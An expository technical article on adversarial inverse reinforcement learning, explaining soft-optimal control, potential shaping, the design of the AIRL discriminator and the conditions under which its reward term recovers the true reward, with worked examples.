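# Recovering a reward with the AIRL discriminator: what its two parts converge to, and when

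## Rewards, soft-optimal behaviour and potential shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses recordings of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it was pursuing. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the method. AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's recorded behaviour from an imitator's. The classifier's score has the fixed form f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g and h are learned functions. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, g converges to the true reward, apart from a constant. The proof's scope depends on a model of how experts choose their actions and on a fact about rewards established nearly two decades before AIRL.

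The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decision making. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a next state s'. The dynamics, or transition kernel, P(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If each state and action leads to exactly one next state, the dynamics are deterministic and can be written s' = T(s,a). A reward function r assigns a number to every step. It may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the next state as well, and this distinction matters later. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

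Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for the policy that earns the most discounted reward on average. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. One reason to do this is that people can demonstrate driving far more easily than they can write down a reward for it, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reason that matters for AIRL is that predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the reward itself. Copying a driver's habits works on the roads where the driver formed them, but may fail on others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the rules they live under change, so a model fitted to their old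 habits will mislead.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any demonstration.

### Entropy-regularised control

An agent that simply maximises reward will typically take the same action every time it visits a state, so its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Human demonstrators also make mistakes, which a model of perfect optimality cannot explain. Most modern work on IRL therefore assumes that the expert maximises the expected discounted sum of r + H, where r is the reward and H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy π in state s. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

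This problem has a neat solution. Let V*(s) be the best achievable value of the objective starting from s, and let Q*(s,a) be the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards, leaving out the entropy of that first choice:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')].

In state s the expert now has to pick action probabilities q that maximise Σₐ qₐQ*(s,a) + H(q). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, solves this with one Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The derivative condition makes log qₐ equal to Q*(s,a) plus a number that is the same for every action, so the probabilities are proportional to exp Q*(s,a). Putting them back into the objective gives

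V*(s) = log Σₐ exp Q*(s,a), and π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a) − V*(s)).

These are the soft Bellman equations and the soft-optimal policy. "Soft" refers to the log-sum-exp, a smoothed maximum that exceeds the largest Q* by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gives the same formulas for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equations have exactly one bounded solution, because substituting a guess into the right-hand side multiplies its largest error by at most γ.

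Taking logarithms of the policy gives the identity on which AIRL rests:

log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a).

The quantity A* is the soft advantage. Suppose a state has two actions, with Q* values of 1 and 0. Then V* = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, the soft advantages are about −0.31 and −1.31, and the expert takes the first action 73% of the time and the second 27%. An observer who saw only those frequencies could take logs and learn that the first action is better by exactly 1, whereas a strict maximiser's choices would show only that it is better.

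The log-probability of an action under the soft-optimal policy combines the reward with the values of the current and next states: log π*(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s). Behaviour reveals only this total, so it doesn't show whether an action is likely because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to high-value states.

Econometricians reached the same equations using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models the agent always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a suitably centred Gumbel distribution (a standard model of extreme values), the choice probabilities match those of the entropy model exactly. The two models therefore cannot be distinguished from data on states and actions, however much is collected, and the econometricians' theorems about what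 can be inferred from choices also apply to IRL.

### Potential shaping

The ambiguity between present and future payoff has a precise form, which researchers first studied for a different purpose. Designers of learning agents often add bonus rewards to speed up training, and careless bonuses backfire: an agent that collects a point for every step towards a goal, with no charge for steps away from it, does best by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses are safe. Their answer was any bonus of the form

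γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, is an arbitrary function of state. Adding it leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the dynamics. Their theorem also runs in the other direction. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless one assumes something further about the MDP. Some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards, Ng and colleagues found, came from bonuses that did not derive from a potential.

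Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second, and so on. When these are added, every term except the first potential cancels, so for a bounded Φ the infinite sum is −Φ(s₀). The bonus therefore changes the return of all policies that start in the same state by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

The 1999 theorem concerns ordinary optimal policies. Soft-optimal policies behave the same way, and the proof takes a few lines. Let r̂ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and try the guess Q̂(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, it comes straight out of the log-sum-exp:

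V̂(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)) = V*(s) − Φ(s).

Now put this into the soft Bellman equation for r̂:

E[r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(V*(s') − Φ(s'))] = E[r + γV*(s')] − Φ(s) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s).

The guess satisfies the equation, which has only one solution, so the guess is that solution. Shaping therefore lowers Q* and V* by the same function of state, which leaves their difference A* and the policy unchanged. Gleave and Toyer give essentially this argument, and Kang gives it with the opposite sign for Φ. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result from a general relation between the solutions of two tasks and use it to speed up learning, the original purpose of shaping.

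The theorem implies that IRL cannot use a soft-optimal expert's demonstrations to distinguish r from r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any Φ, however many demonstrations there are.

### When the environment changes

If the learned reward will only ever serve in the environment that produced the demonstrations, none of this does any harm, since every shaped version leads back to the expert's policy. It might seem that the theorem also covers new environments, because shaping is safe under all dynamics. But that guarantee requires the bonus to use the state in which the agent actually arrives. A reward that depends only on the state and action has no access to s'. Under deterministic dynamics T, its shaped version is

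r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s),

and the old transitions T are now part of the function. Suppose the dynamics change to T'. The same formula then equals a correctly shaped reward for T' plus a remainder, γ[Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a))]. The remainder varies from action to action, and it favours actions that used to lead to states of high potential, wherever they lead now.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP of three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A and from B the only move is back to S. Leaving A earns +1 and leaving B earns −1, so the agent should go round through A for ever. Take γ = 1, as they do, and the potentials Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. Shaping then moves each payment one step earlier:

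| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From S, action a | 0 | +1 |
| From S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| From A, back to S | +1 | 0 |
| From B, back to S | −1 | 0 |

With the rewards in either column, the agent goes through A. If the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the agent switches to b under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, a still earns +1, so the agent keeps choosing it and passes through B on every circuit, collecting −1 in true reward each time.

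The same reversal occurs with a soft-optimal agent. With γ = 0.9 and the same potentials, the Q* values of the two actions in S differ by 1.8 under both rewards, so the agent picks a about 86% of the time. After the swap, an agent with the true reward picks b about 86% of the time, while an agent with the shaped reward still picks a at the same rate as before.

In the extreme case, the potential is Φ = V*, which turns the reward into the soft advantage, log π*(a|s). With this reward, V = 0 everywhere solves the soft Bellman equations under any dynamics, because the expert's action probabilities sum to one and log 1 = 0. The soft-optimal policy is therefore π* in every environment. The reward encodes how the expert acts but not what the expert is trying to achieve, and Fu and colleagues report several experiments in which agents trained on it merely mimicked the expert after the environment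 had changed. They call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set.

Letting the learned reward depend on s' does not by itself solve the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that behaviour depends on such a reward only through its average over next states. The demonstrations therefore don't constrain the reward for a transition that never occurs in training, and the agent will act on that arbitrary value if the new environment makes the transition possible.

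### Three senses of recovery

"Recovering the reward" can therefore mean different things. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, data determine a reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) likewise define identifiability relative to a chosen class of equivalent rewards, so the same data can be enough to identify the reward under one choice of class but not under another.

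The weakest sense is recovery up to shaping. It is enough for imitation in the original environment. For transfer it may be worth little, as the three-state example shows, though not every change of dynamics is so unkind. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes the ambiguity left by one environment as a subspace specific to that environment, and a reward learned there transfers to new dynamics only if the corresponding subspaces overlap sufficiently. (Which rewards are consistent with given behaviour, exactly, is a question with its own literature.)

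Recovery up to a constant is much stronger, and Fu and colleagues proved it for g. Adding a number k to every reward is a case of shaping, with the constant potential Φ = −k/(1 − γ). This potential has the same value at the old and new next states, so the problematic remainder above is zero and the reward can transfer to any dynamics. In tasks that end, however, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, so the only constant potential allowed is zero. Adding +1 to the reward at every step before the end changes such a task, because it makes longer episodes more attractive.

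Recovering the reward exactly requires information that the demonstrations don't contain. Econometricians commonly supply it by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Kang explains that a classic study of when to replace bus engines specifies the cost of a new engine as part of its model. Once that action's reward is known, the expert's choice probabilities and the dynamics determine the rewards of all the other actions.

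All three senses take the strength of the entropy term as given. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor does not change an ordinary optimal policy, but Gleave and Toyer note that it changes a soft-optimal one, making it less random if the factor is above 1 and more random if it is below. In a one-off choice between rewards of 1 and 0, doubling the rewards raises the probability of the better action from 73% to 88%. If entropy enters the objective with a weight α instead of 1, the policy becomes exp((Q* − V*)/α), with V* redefined to match, and Haarnoja and colleagues remark that one can fold 1/α into the reward. An expert with reward r and weight α therefore behaves exactly like one with reward r/α and weight 1. An analyst who assumes a weight of 1 when the expert's was 0.1 will infer a reward ten times too large. This error does not affect a planner that ignores entropy, but it would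 matter to anyone who combined the inferred reward with another in different units, such as a hand-written safety penalty, which would then count for a tenth as much as intended.

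## How the discriminator came to contain a reward and a potential, 2016 to 2017

AIRL's classifier descends from a way of fitting rewards by maximum likelihood. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, assumes that the expert produces a whole trajectory τ with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

p_θ(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z.

Here θ is the parameters of the learned reward, R_θ(τ) is the sum of that reward along the trajectory, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R_θ(τ)) over every trajectory the environment allows. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the formula gives the soft-optimal expert's distribution over whole trajectories. Multiplying the expert's action probabilities along a trajectory gives exp(R(τ) − V*(s₀)), because the intermediate values cancel, so log Z is the value of the starting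 state. With random transitions, the formula describes a different agent. Gleave and Toyer show that this agent favours gambles, because a trajectory with a large payoff can be very likely under the formula even if no policy could produce it that often.

To fit the reward, one adjusts θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

E_expert[∇R_θ(τ)] − E_pθ[∇R_θ(τ)],

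so each update raises the reward along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along those that the current reward would itself produce. The first average needs only the demonstrations. The second requires a solution to the whole reinforcement learning problem after every update. Early implementations computed Z exactly by dynamic programming, which is practical only in small, discrete environments with known dynamics.

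Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, estimates Z by importance sampling instead. It draws trajectories from a policy and weights each by exp(R_θ(τ)) divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is poor if the policy rarely produces the high-reward trajectories that contribute most to Z, so the algorithm keeps training the policy on the current reward and mixes demonstrations into the sample.

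### A classifier with the policy filled in

Alternating between a reward and a policy in this way resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which produces artificial samples, and a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a sample is real. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that the two procedures are equivalent for one particular discriminator.

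Suppose real samples have density p and generated ones have density q. At each point x the best discriminator maximises p log D + q log(1 − D), and setting the derivative to zero gives D = p/(p + q). In most GANs the discriminator has to learn this whole ratio, because nobody can compute q for, say, a generator of images. A policy is different, since its action probabilities are available. Finn and colleagues therefore inserted the policy's density π(τ) into the formula and left only the expert's density to learn:

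D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)), where f(τ) = R_θ(τ) − log Z.

The log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal f(τ) − log π(τ). This is ordinary logistic regression with the known quantity log π(τ) subtracted from the sigmoid's input and log Z as a trainable bias.

The equivalence has three parts. At the best value of the bias, D averages exactly 1/2 over an equal mixture of expert and policy trajectories. Written out, that condition is

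Z = E_mix[exp R_θ(τ) / (½ exp(R_θ(τ))/Z + ½ π(τ))],

which is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, demonstrations included. At this Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective, provided one holds the importance weights fixed while differentiating. Finally, the generator's loss reduces to minus the expected reward, minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant. A footnote in the paper remarks that random transitions change little, because their probabilities cancel from the likelihood ratios. That is true of the classifier, but it doesn't remove the underlying model's bias towards gambles.

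Filling in π(τ) also makes the best f(τ) equal to the log of the expert's density, whatever trajectories the policy currently produces. Finn and colleagues expected this to make training more stable.

The filled-in density also distinguishes this design from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016) had introduced a few months earlier in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL's discriminator is an unrestricted network that takes a state and an action. Training the policy against it brings the imitator's distribution of state-action pairs closer to the expert's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. GAIL imitates well. On most of the simulated locomotion tasks in the paper, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. But once the two distributions match, the network's best output is 1/2 for every pair, which contains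 no information about the reward. Before they match, its log-odds are the log of a ratio of visit frequencies, and they change whenever the imitator does.

Finn and colleagues' discriminator also outputs 1/2 everywhere by the end of training, but this implies that f(τ) equals log π(τ), and f is a separate function that one can keep afterward.

### From trajectories to single transitions

Finn and colleagues' paper was theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory discriminator, it performed badly on everything except the simplest task, balancing a pendulum. Estimates based on whole trajectories have high variance, and the discriminator easily overfits. On a simulated four-legged walker, the trajectory version scored 461, against 1,239 for the version that replaced it and 1,538 for the expert. The replacement classifies one step at a time:

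D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Its loss is the usual one for a binary classifier, summed over time steps:

L = −E_expert[log D(s,a)] − E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))].

At each step the policy receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. The two logarithms share a denominator:

log D = f − log(exp f + π) and log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp f + π).

Subtracting them leaves f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's own actions, −log π is the policy's entropy, so a policy trained on this signal maximises f plus entropy, which is the soft-optimal objective with f in place of the reward. For instance, if f is −0.31 for an action that the policy takes half the time, the signal is −0.31 + 0.69 = 0.38. If the policy already takes the action 73% of the time, the signal is zero. (The background section of the AIRL paper prints the trajectory version of this signal with the sign reversed, which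 would train the policy to look unlike the expert. The derivation in the appendix has it right.)

The log-odds of a trajectory are the sum over its steps of f(s,a) − log π(a|s), plus a constant, so it is natural to classify single steps by treating each term as the log-odds of its own step. Kang points out that this differs from marginalising the trajectory model to find the probability that a single transition came from the expert, which would have to account for all the times and histories that can lead to that transition. Kang calls the one-step form a local surrogate and justifies it by two results. It gives the entropy-regularised signal just derived, and its discriminator gradient has the same form as the maximum-entropy one. The second result requires replacing the trajectory model's intractable distribution over transitions with one built from the current policy.

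Solving for the best f against a fixed policy shows what the change costs. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit state s. The expert produces the pair (s,a) with frequency d_E(s)π_E(a|s), and the policy with frequency d_π(s)π(a|s). The best classifier's odds are the ratio of these two, while the formula for D makes the odds exp f(s,a)/π(a|s). Equating them gives

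f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)).

The imitator's action probabilities cancel out of f, but its state frequencies remain. If the imitator reaches some state half as often as the expert does, f is higher there by log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every action than it would be if both reached it equally often. f therefore keeps only part of the independence that Finn and colleagues had gained, and it describes the expert alone only when the imitator visits each state as often as the expert does.

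The link to maximum likelihood has a similar gap. Gradient descent on the loss pushes f up on each expert step in proportion to 1 − D and down on each policy step in proportion to D. When D is 1/2 on both, the update is half the maximum-entropy gradient. Gleave and Toyer prove this correspondence for undiscounted, deterministic environments, assuming that f is already the soft advantage of some reward and that the policy is soft-optimal for that reward. They note that nothing guarantees that f is a soft advantage at any point in training, and they regard the theorem as intuition for why AIRL often works rather than as a proof that it converges. Practitioners also routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems, where the correspondence does not hold.

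### What the score converges to

Suppose that training nevertheless reaches the matched optimum, where the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere. The formula for D then requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), and for a soft-optimal expert

f*(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A*(s,a).

The policy is also optimal at this point, because π_E is the soft-optimal policy for the reward log π_E. The argument assumes realizability, meaning that the functions available for f include A*. It also doesn't establish that training reaches this point, and Kang lists the familiar ways GAN training can fail: the alternating updates may not converge, may collapse onto a few behaviours, or may settle at the wrong point.

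A small example shows what f* looks like. An agent starts in S, where action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The only action in A and in B is to exit, which ends the episode. Exiting from A gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. Without discounting, Q*(S, a) = 1 and Q*(S, b) = 0, so, as before, V*(S) ≈ 1.31 and the expert chooses a 73% of the time.

| Step | True reward | f* |
|---|---|---|
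| From S, action a | 0 | −0.31 |
| From S, action b | 0 | −1.31 |
| From A, exit | 1 | 0 |
| From B, exit | 0 | 0 |

Along each of the two possible trajectories, f* adds up to the true total reward minus log Z, which is 1.31. So the one-step scores and the trajectory score agree at the matched optimum. But because the agent has no choice at A, f* moves the reward from there to one step earlier, where it appears as a higher score for a than for b.

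An agent trained on such a reward in a new environment still acts as the expert did in the old one, so Fu and colleagues call the reward "heavily entangled".

The function f* also contains only what the expert's choice frequencies already showed, so an analyst who wanted only log π_E could fit a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning. Finn and colleagues prefer adversarial training for imitation because a supervised policy's small mistakes take it into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes. Their argument concerns the policy's behaviour and doesn't make the advantage a better reward.

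### A reward term and a shaping term

The obvious way to obtain a more portable reward would be to let f depend on the state alone. The discriminator could not then do its job, because f(s) has the same value for every action in a state and log π_E(a|s) does not. Fu and colleagues' solution was to keep a state-only reward inside a score that can still vary with the action:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

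D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the target soft advantage is r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s), so g = r and h = V* reproduce it exactly. In the example, these are g(A) = 1 and g = 0 elsewhere, with h(S) = 1.31, h(A) = 1, h(B) = 0 and h = 0 at the end. Action a in S then scores 0 + 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, and the exit from A scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, as in the table. Two actions in the same state can score differently only if they lead to different states. After training, one discards h and keeps g, in which the payment is again at A.

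Much depends on restricting g to the state. Fu and colleagues' general formula also allows g(s,a), but then the split becomes arbitrary. Under deterministic dynamics T, Kang notes, one can choose any bounded h whatever and set

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(T(s,a)) + h(s),

and the total is still correct. With h = 0, g is simply the advantage again. A state-only g rules out most of these choices, and whether it rules out all the wrong ones depends on how the environment connects its states.

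Training starts from a set of expert trajectories, an initial policy and initial functions g and h. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression to separate expert transitions from the policy's, using the policy's action probabilities in the formula for D.
3. Compute log D − log(1 − D) for the policy's transitions.
4. Improve the policy with that signal as its reward, using any policy optimisation method.

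The policy's signal in step 3 contains all of f, including the shaping term. A policy is trained on g alone only when the reward is transferred to a new environment.

Fu and colleagues' implementation departs from the derivation in places. A reward trained only against the latest policy can lose the signal it gave to earlier ones, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. They therefore included policy samples from the previous 20 iterations in step 2, although the derivation assumes that all policy samples come from the current policy. They also set the weight on entropy to 0.1 for their three locomotion benchmarks. If this replaces the weight of 1 in the derivation, the policy no longer settles at π_E. In a one-off choice with f = log π_E, it would pick actions with probability proportional to π_E¹⁰, so an action that π_E picks 73% of the time would be picked almost every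 time.

### Uchibe's density ratio

A score made of a reward and a difference of values appeared in print before AIRL. *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2017), published online the month before AIRL, compares the state transitions of an optimal agent with those of a baseline. The log of their density ratio equals part of the reward plus a difference of value functions, and logistic regression can estimate that ratio from samples. A conference paper, *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (2016), gives the same identity and traces it to an even earlier method with a linear reward.

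Both papers derive the identity for linearly solvable MDPs, a special class in which the agent sets the probabilities of next states directly instead of choosing among actions. A baseline p₀(s'|s) describes what happens without control. For choosing a different distribution p, the agent pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is the average of log(p/p₀) under p. Its value function satisfies

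V(s) = r(s) + max_p Σ p(s'|s)[γV(s') − log(p(s'|s)/p₀(s'|s))].

The same constrained maximisation that produced the soft-optimal policy gives a best p* proportional to p₀(s'|s) exp(γV(s')). The log of the normalising sum is V(s) − r(s), and therefore

log(p*(s'|s)/p₀(s'|s)) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

The right-hand side is AIRL's score with g = r and h = V. The "part of the reward" in Uchibe's statement is r(s), and the remainder is the penalty for departing from the baseline. In this class, the identity is exact for every possible next state, even though next states are random, because the agent chooses their distribution. In an ordinary MDP, the agent chooses only an action, and the environment fixes the resulting distribution of next states.

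AIRL's deterministic case is a special case of Uchibe's setting when each of K actions leads to a different next state. Choosing an action is then the same as choosing the next state. The divergence from a uniform baseline is log K minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing it is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus, up to a constant.

Fu and colleagues list Uchibe's method among the closest to theirs, but note that it does not alternate reward learning with policy improvement. They consider this alternation crucial for performance, based on earlier results with guided cost learning. Their experiments do not include Uchibe's method, so they do not test this directly. Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, later extended the log-ratio approach to entropy-regularised MDPs and combined it with policy learning. *Model-Based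 Imitation Learning Using Entropy Regularization of Model and Policy* (2022) describes both AIRL and Uchibe's logistic-regression method as using a discriminator built from a reward and a state-value function. It cites GAIL's lack of this structure as one reason GAIL needs so much interaction with the environment.

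## The 2017 theorem: what g and h converge to when transitions are deterministic

At the matched optimum, AIRL's score equals the expert's soft advantage. Many pairs of functions g and h can add up to that score, so the equality alone doesn't show that g is the reward. Theorem C.1, in the appendix to Fu and colleagues, gives conditions under which only one division is possible, apart from a constant. It makes five assumptions:

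1. The true reward r(s) depends only on the current state.
2. The learned reward term g(s) also depends only on the current state.
3. Transitions are deterministic, so s' = T(s,a).
4. The dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition.
5. Training has reached the matched optimum, so g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = A*(s,a) on every transition.

The conclusion is that g equals r plus a constant and h equals V* plus a constant.

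The decomposability condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in a single move from the same state. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. Being able to travel from x to y is not enough to link them.

### The proof

With a state-only reward and deterministic transitions, Q*(s,a) = r(s) + γV*(s'). The fifth assumption then becomes

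g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s') − V*(s).

Let Δ = h − V* be the error in the shaping term and δ = g − r the error in the reward term. Moving everything to one side gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0 on every transition.

Now fix a state s and compare two actions, one leading to x and the other to y. The first two terms are the same for both actions, so γΔ(x) = γΔ(y), and if γ is above zero, Δ(x) = Δ(y). The error in h is therefore equal at any two states that are linked in one step. It is also equal along any chain of links, and under decomposability the chains reach every state. So Δ is a single number c. Putting c back into the equation gives δ(s) = c − γc, and hence

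h(s) = V*(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

Fu and colleagues prove the theorem using a general lemma. In a decomposable environment, knowing the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next state on every transition determines each function up to a constant. The lemma also holds for random transitions. The proof of the theorem uses determinism only at the start, where the next state in AIRL's score must be the same as the one in the Bellman equation.

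Kang's version, which uses Δ and δ, shows that each of the two constants determines the other, a relation the 2017 statement does not give. Adding k to the reward in every state raises every value by k/(1 − γ). With k = (1 − γ)c, that increase is c, so h is the soft value function of g. Only the overall level of the two functions is unknown. When γ is close to 1, a large error in the level of h corresponds to a small one in g. At γ = 0.99, for example, if h is 10 too high everywhere, g is 0.1 too high.

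Gleave and Toyer add the requirement that γ be positive. If γ were zero, an expert with a state-only reward would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so it would choose uniformly at random whatever the reward was.

### Two states and two actions

An example environment has two states, A and B. In both states the agent can choose "go to A" or "go to B". The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and γ = 0.5. A and B are linked, because an agent in A can move to either.

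Both states have the same future value, L = log(exp(V*(A)/2) + exp(V*(B)/2)), so V*(A) = 1 + L and V*(B) = L. Substituting these into the definition of L gives L = L/2 + log(1 + e^0.5), so V*(B) ≈ 1.948 and V*(A) ≈ 2.948. In either state, the expert goes to A with probability 62% (log-probability −0.474) and to B with probability 38% (log-probability −0.974).

An analyst who knows only these log-probabilities, the dynamics and γ has one equation for each transition:

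| Transition | Equation |
|---|---|
| A to A | g(A) + 0.5h(A) − h(A) = −0.474 |
| A to B | g(A) + 0.5h(B) − h(A) = −0.974 |
| B to A | g(B) + 0.5h(A) − h(B) = −0.474 |
| B to B | g(B) + 0.5h(B) − h(B) = −0.974 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5(h(A) − h(B)) = 0.5, so h is 1 higher in A than in B. Subtracting the third from the first gives g(A) − g(B) = h(A) − h(B), so g is also 1 higher in A, which matches the true reward gap.

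The overall level of h is still undetermined. Setting h(B) = 0 gives h(A) = 1, g(A) = 0.026 and g(B) = −0.974, while setting h(B) = 1.948 gives the true values and rewards. The two solutions differ by 1.948 in h and by half as much in g, which matches the theorem at γ = 0.5.

The expert behaves identically in A and B, so only its preference for moving to A shows which state gives the reward. The log-odds of moving to A rather than B are 0.5, and discounting has halved the difference in value, so being in A must be worth 1 more than being in B. Both states offer the same options afterwards, so the whole difference must be reward received in A.

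The same procedure works in any environment that meets the conditions. The log-odds of two actions in a state, divided by γ, give the difference in h between the states they lead to. Combining these differences along chains of linked states extends them to all states, and subtraction then gives g. If the expert's action probabilities are known, this requires no adversarial training. It does require the correct discount factor. An analyst who assumed γ = 0.9 in this example would divide 0.5 by 0.9 and get an incorrect reward gap of 0.56.

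### If the reward depends on the action

The fourth equation in the table is redundant, because the first minus the second equals the third minus the fourth. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's log-odds for A over B must therefore be the same in both states, so the assumption of a state-only reward can be tested. Suppose that switching states reduced the expert's reward by 0.5. Its log-odds for going to A would then be 1 higher in A than in B, and no state-only g and h could reproduce both log-odds. AIRL could not reach the matched optimum, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about the g that training produced.

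A reward for arriving in a state causes fewer problems. If the true reward is v(s'), the score can still match the advantage exactly, with g(s) = v(s)/γ and h = V* + v/γ, up to the usual constants. In the two-state environment, a reward of 1 for arriving in A would make g higher by 2 in A. The factor of 2 offsets the extra discounting, because g gives the reward one step later. The learned reward is then a shaped version of the true one. Since the true reward depends on the state in which the agent actually arrives, the two agree on the best policy under any dynamics.

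One could instead let g depend on the action. The score can then match any advantage, but any h fits again, so g is the true reward only up to shaping. In the two-state example, h = 0 gives g = −0.474 for "go to A" and g = −0.974 for "go to B" in both states, so being in A no longer adds any reward. If the two actions later swapped their effects, an agent trained on this g would still choose "go to A" 62% of the time, which would now take it to B.

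Kang points out that the econometricians' remedy, fixing one action's payoff in every state, also works at the matched optimum when transitions are deterministic. The econirl documentation page *IRL Identification Boundaries* describes a variant, AIRL-Het, that applies this remedy by using known payoffs to anchor rewards that depend on the action.

### If links are missing

When the states fall into several groups with no links between them, the proof shows only that the error in h is constant within each group. The constant can differ between groups, and these differences become part of g.

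Gleave and Toyer give a gridworld as an example. Colour the squares like a checkerboard and let every action move the agent to an adjacent square. From an even square the agent can reach only odd squares, and from an odd square only even ones. So an even square and an odd square are never alternatives in the same choice, and no chain of links joins them. If the error in h is c₀ on even squares and c₁ on odd ones, the equation from the proof gives

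g = r + c₀ − γc₁ on even squares and g = r + c₁ − γc₀ on odd squares.

Since c₀ and c₁ are arbitrary, one can add any number to the reward of every even square and any other number to the reward of every odd square without changing the expert's behaviour. The agent alternates between even and odd squares whatever it does, so it cannot collect either number more often by acting differently.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the goal is an odd square with reward 1, and all other squares have reward 0. With c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0, the learned reward is 1 on every even square, 0.1 at the goal and −0.9 on the other odd squares. An agent trained on this reward behaves perfectly in the original grid. It also does so if the walls are moved, because it still has to alternate between even and odd squares. But if the grid let the agent stay where it is, it would maximize the learned reward by going to any even square and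 staying there.

If the original environment has a "stay" action, this can't happen. From any square, the agent can then either stay or move to a neighbour, which links the two colours. More generally, Fu and colleagues note that adding self-transitions to an environment in which every state is reachable from every other makes it decomposable. A few can be enough. In many gridworlds, an agent that walks into a wall stays put, and a single square where this can happen links the two colours.

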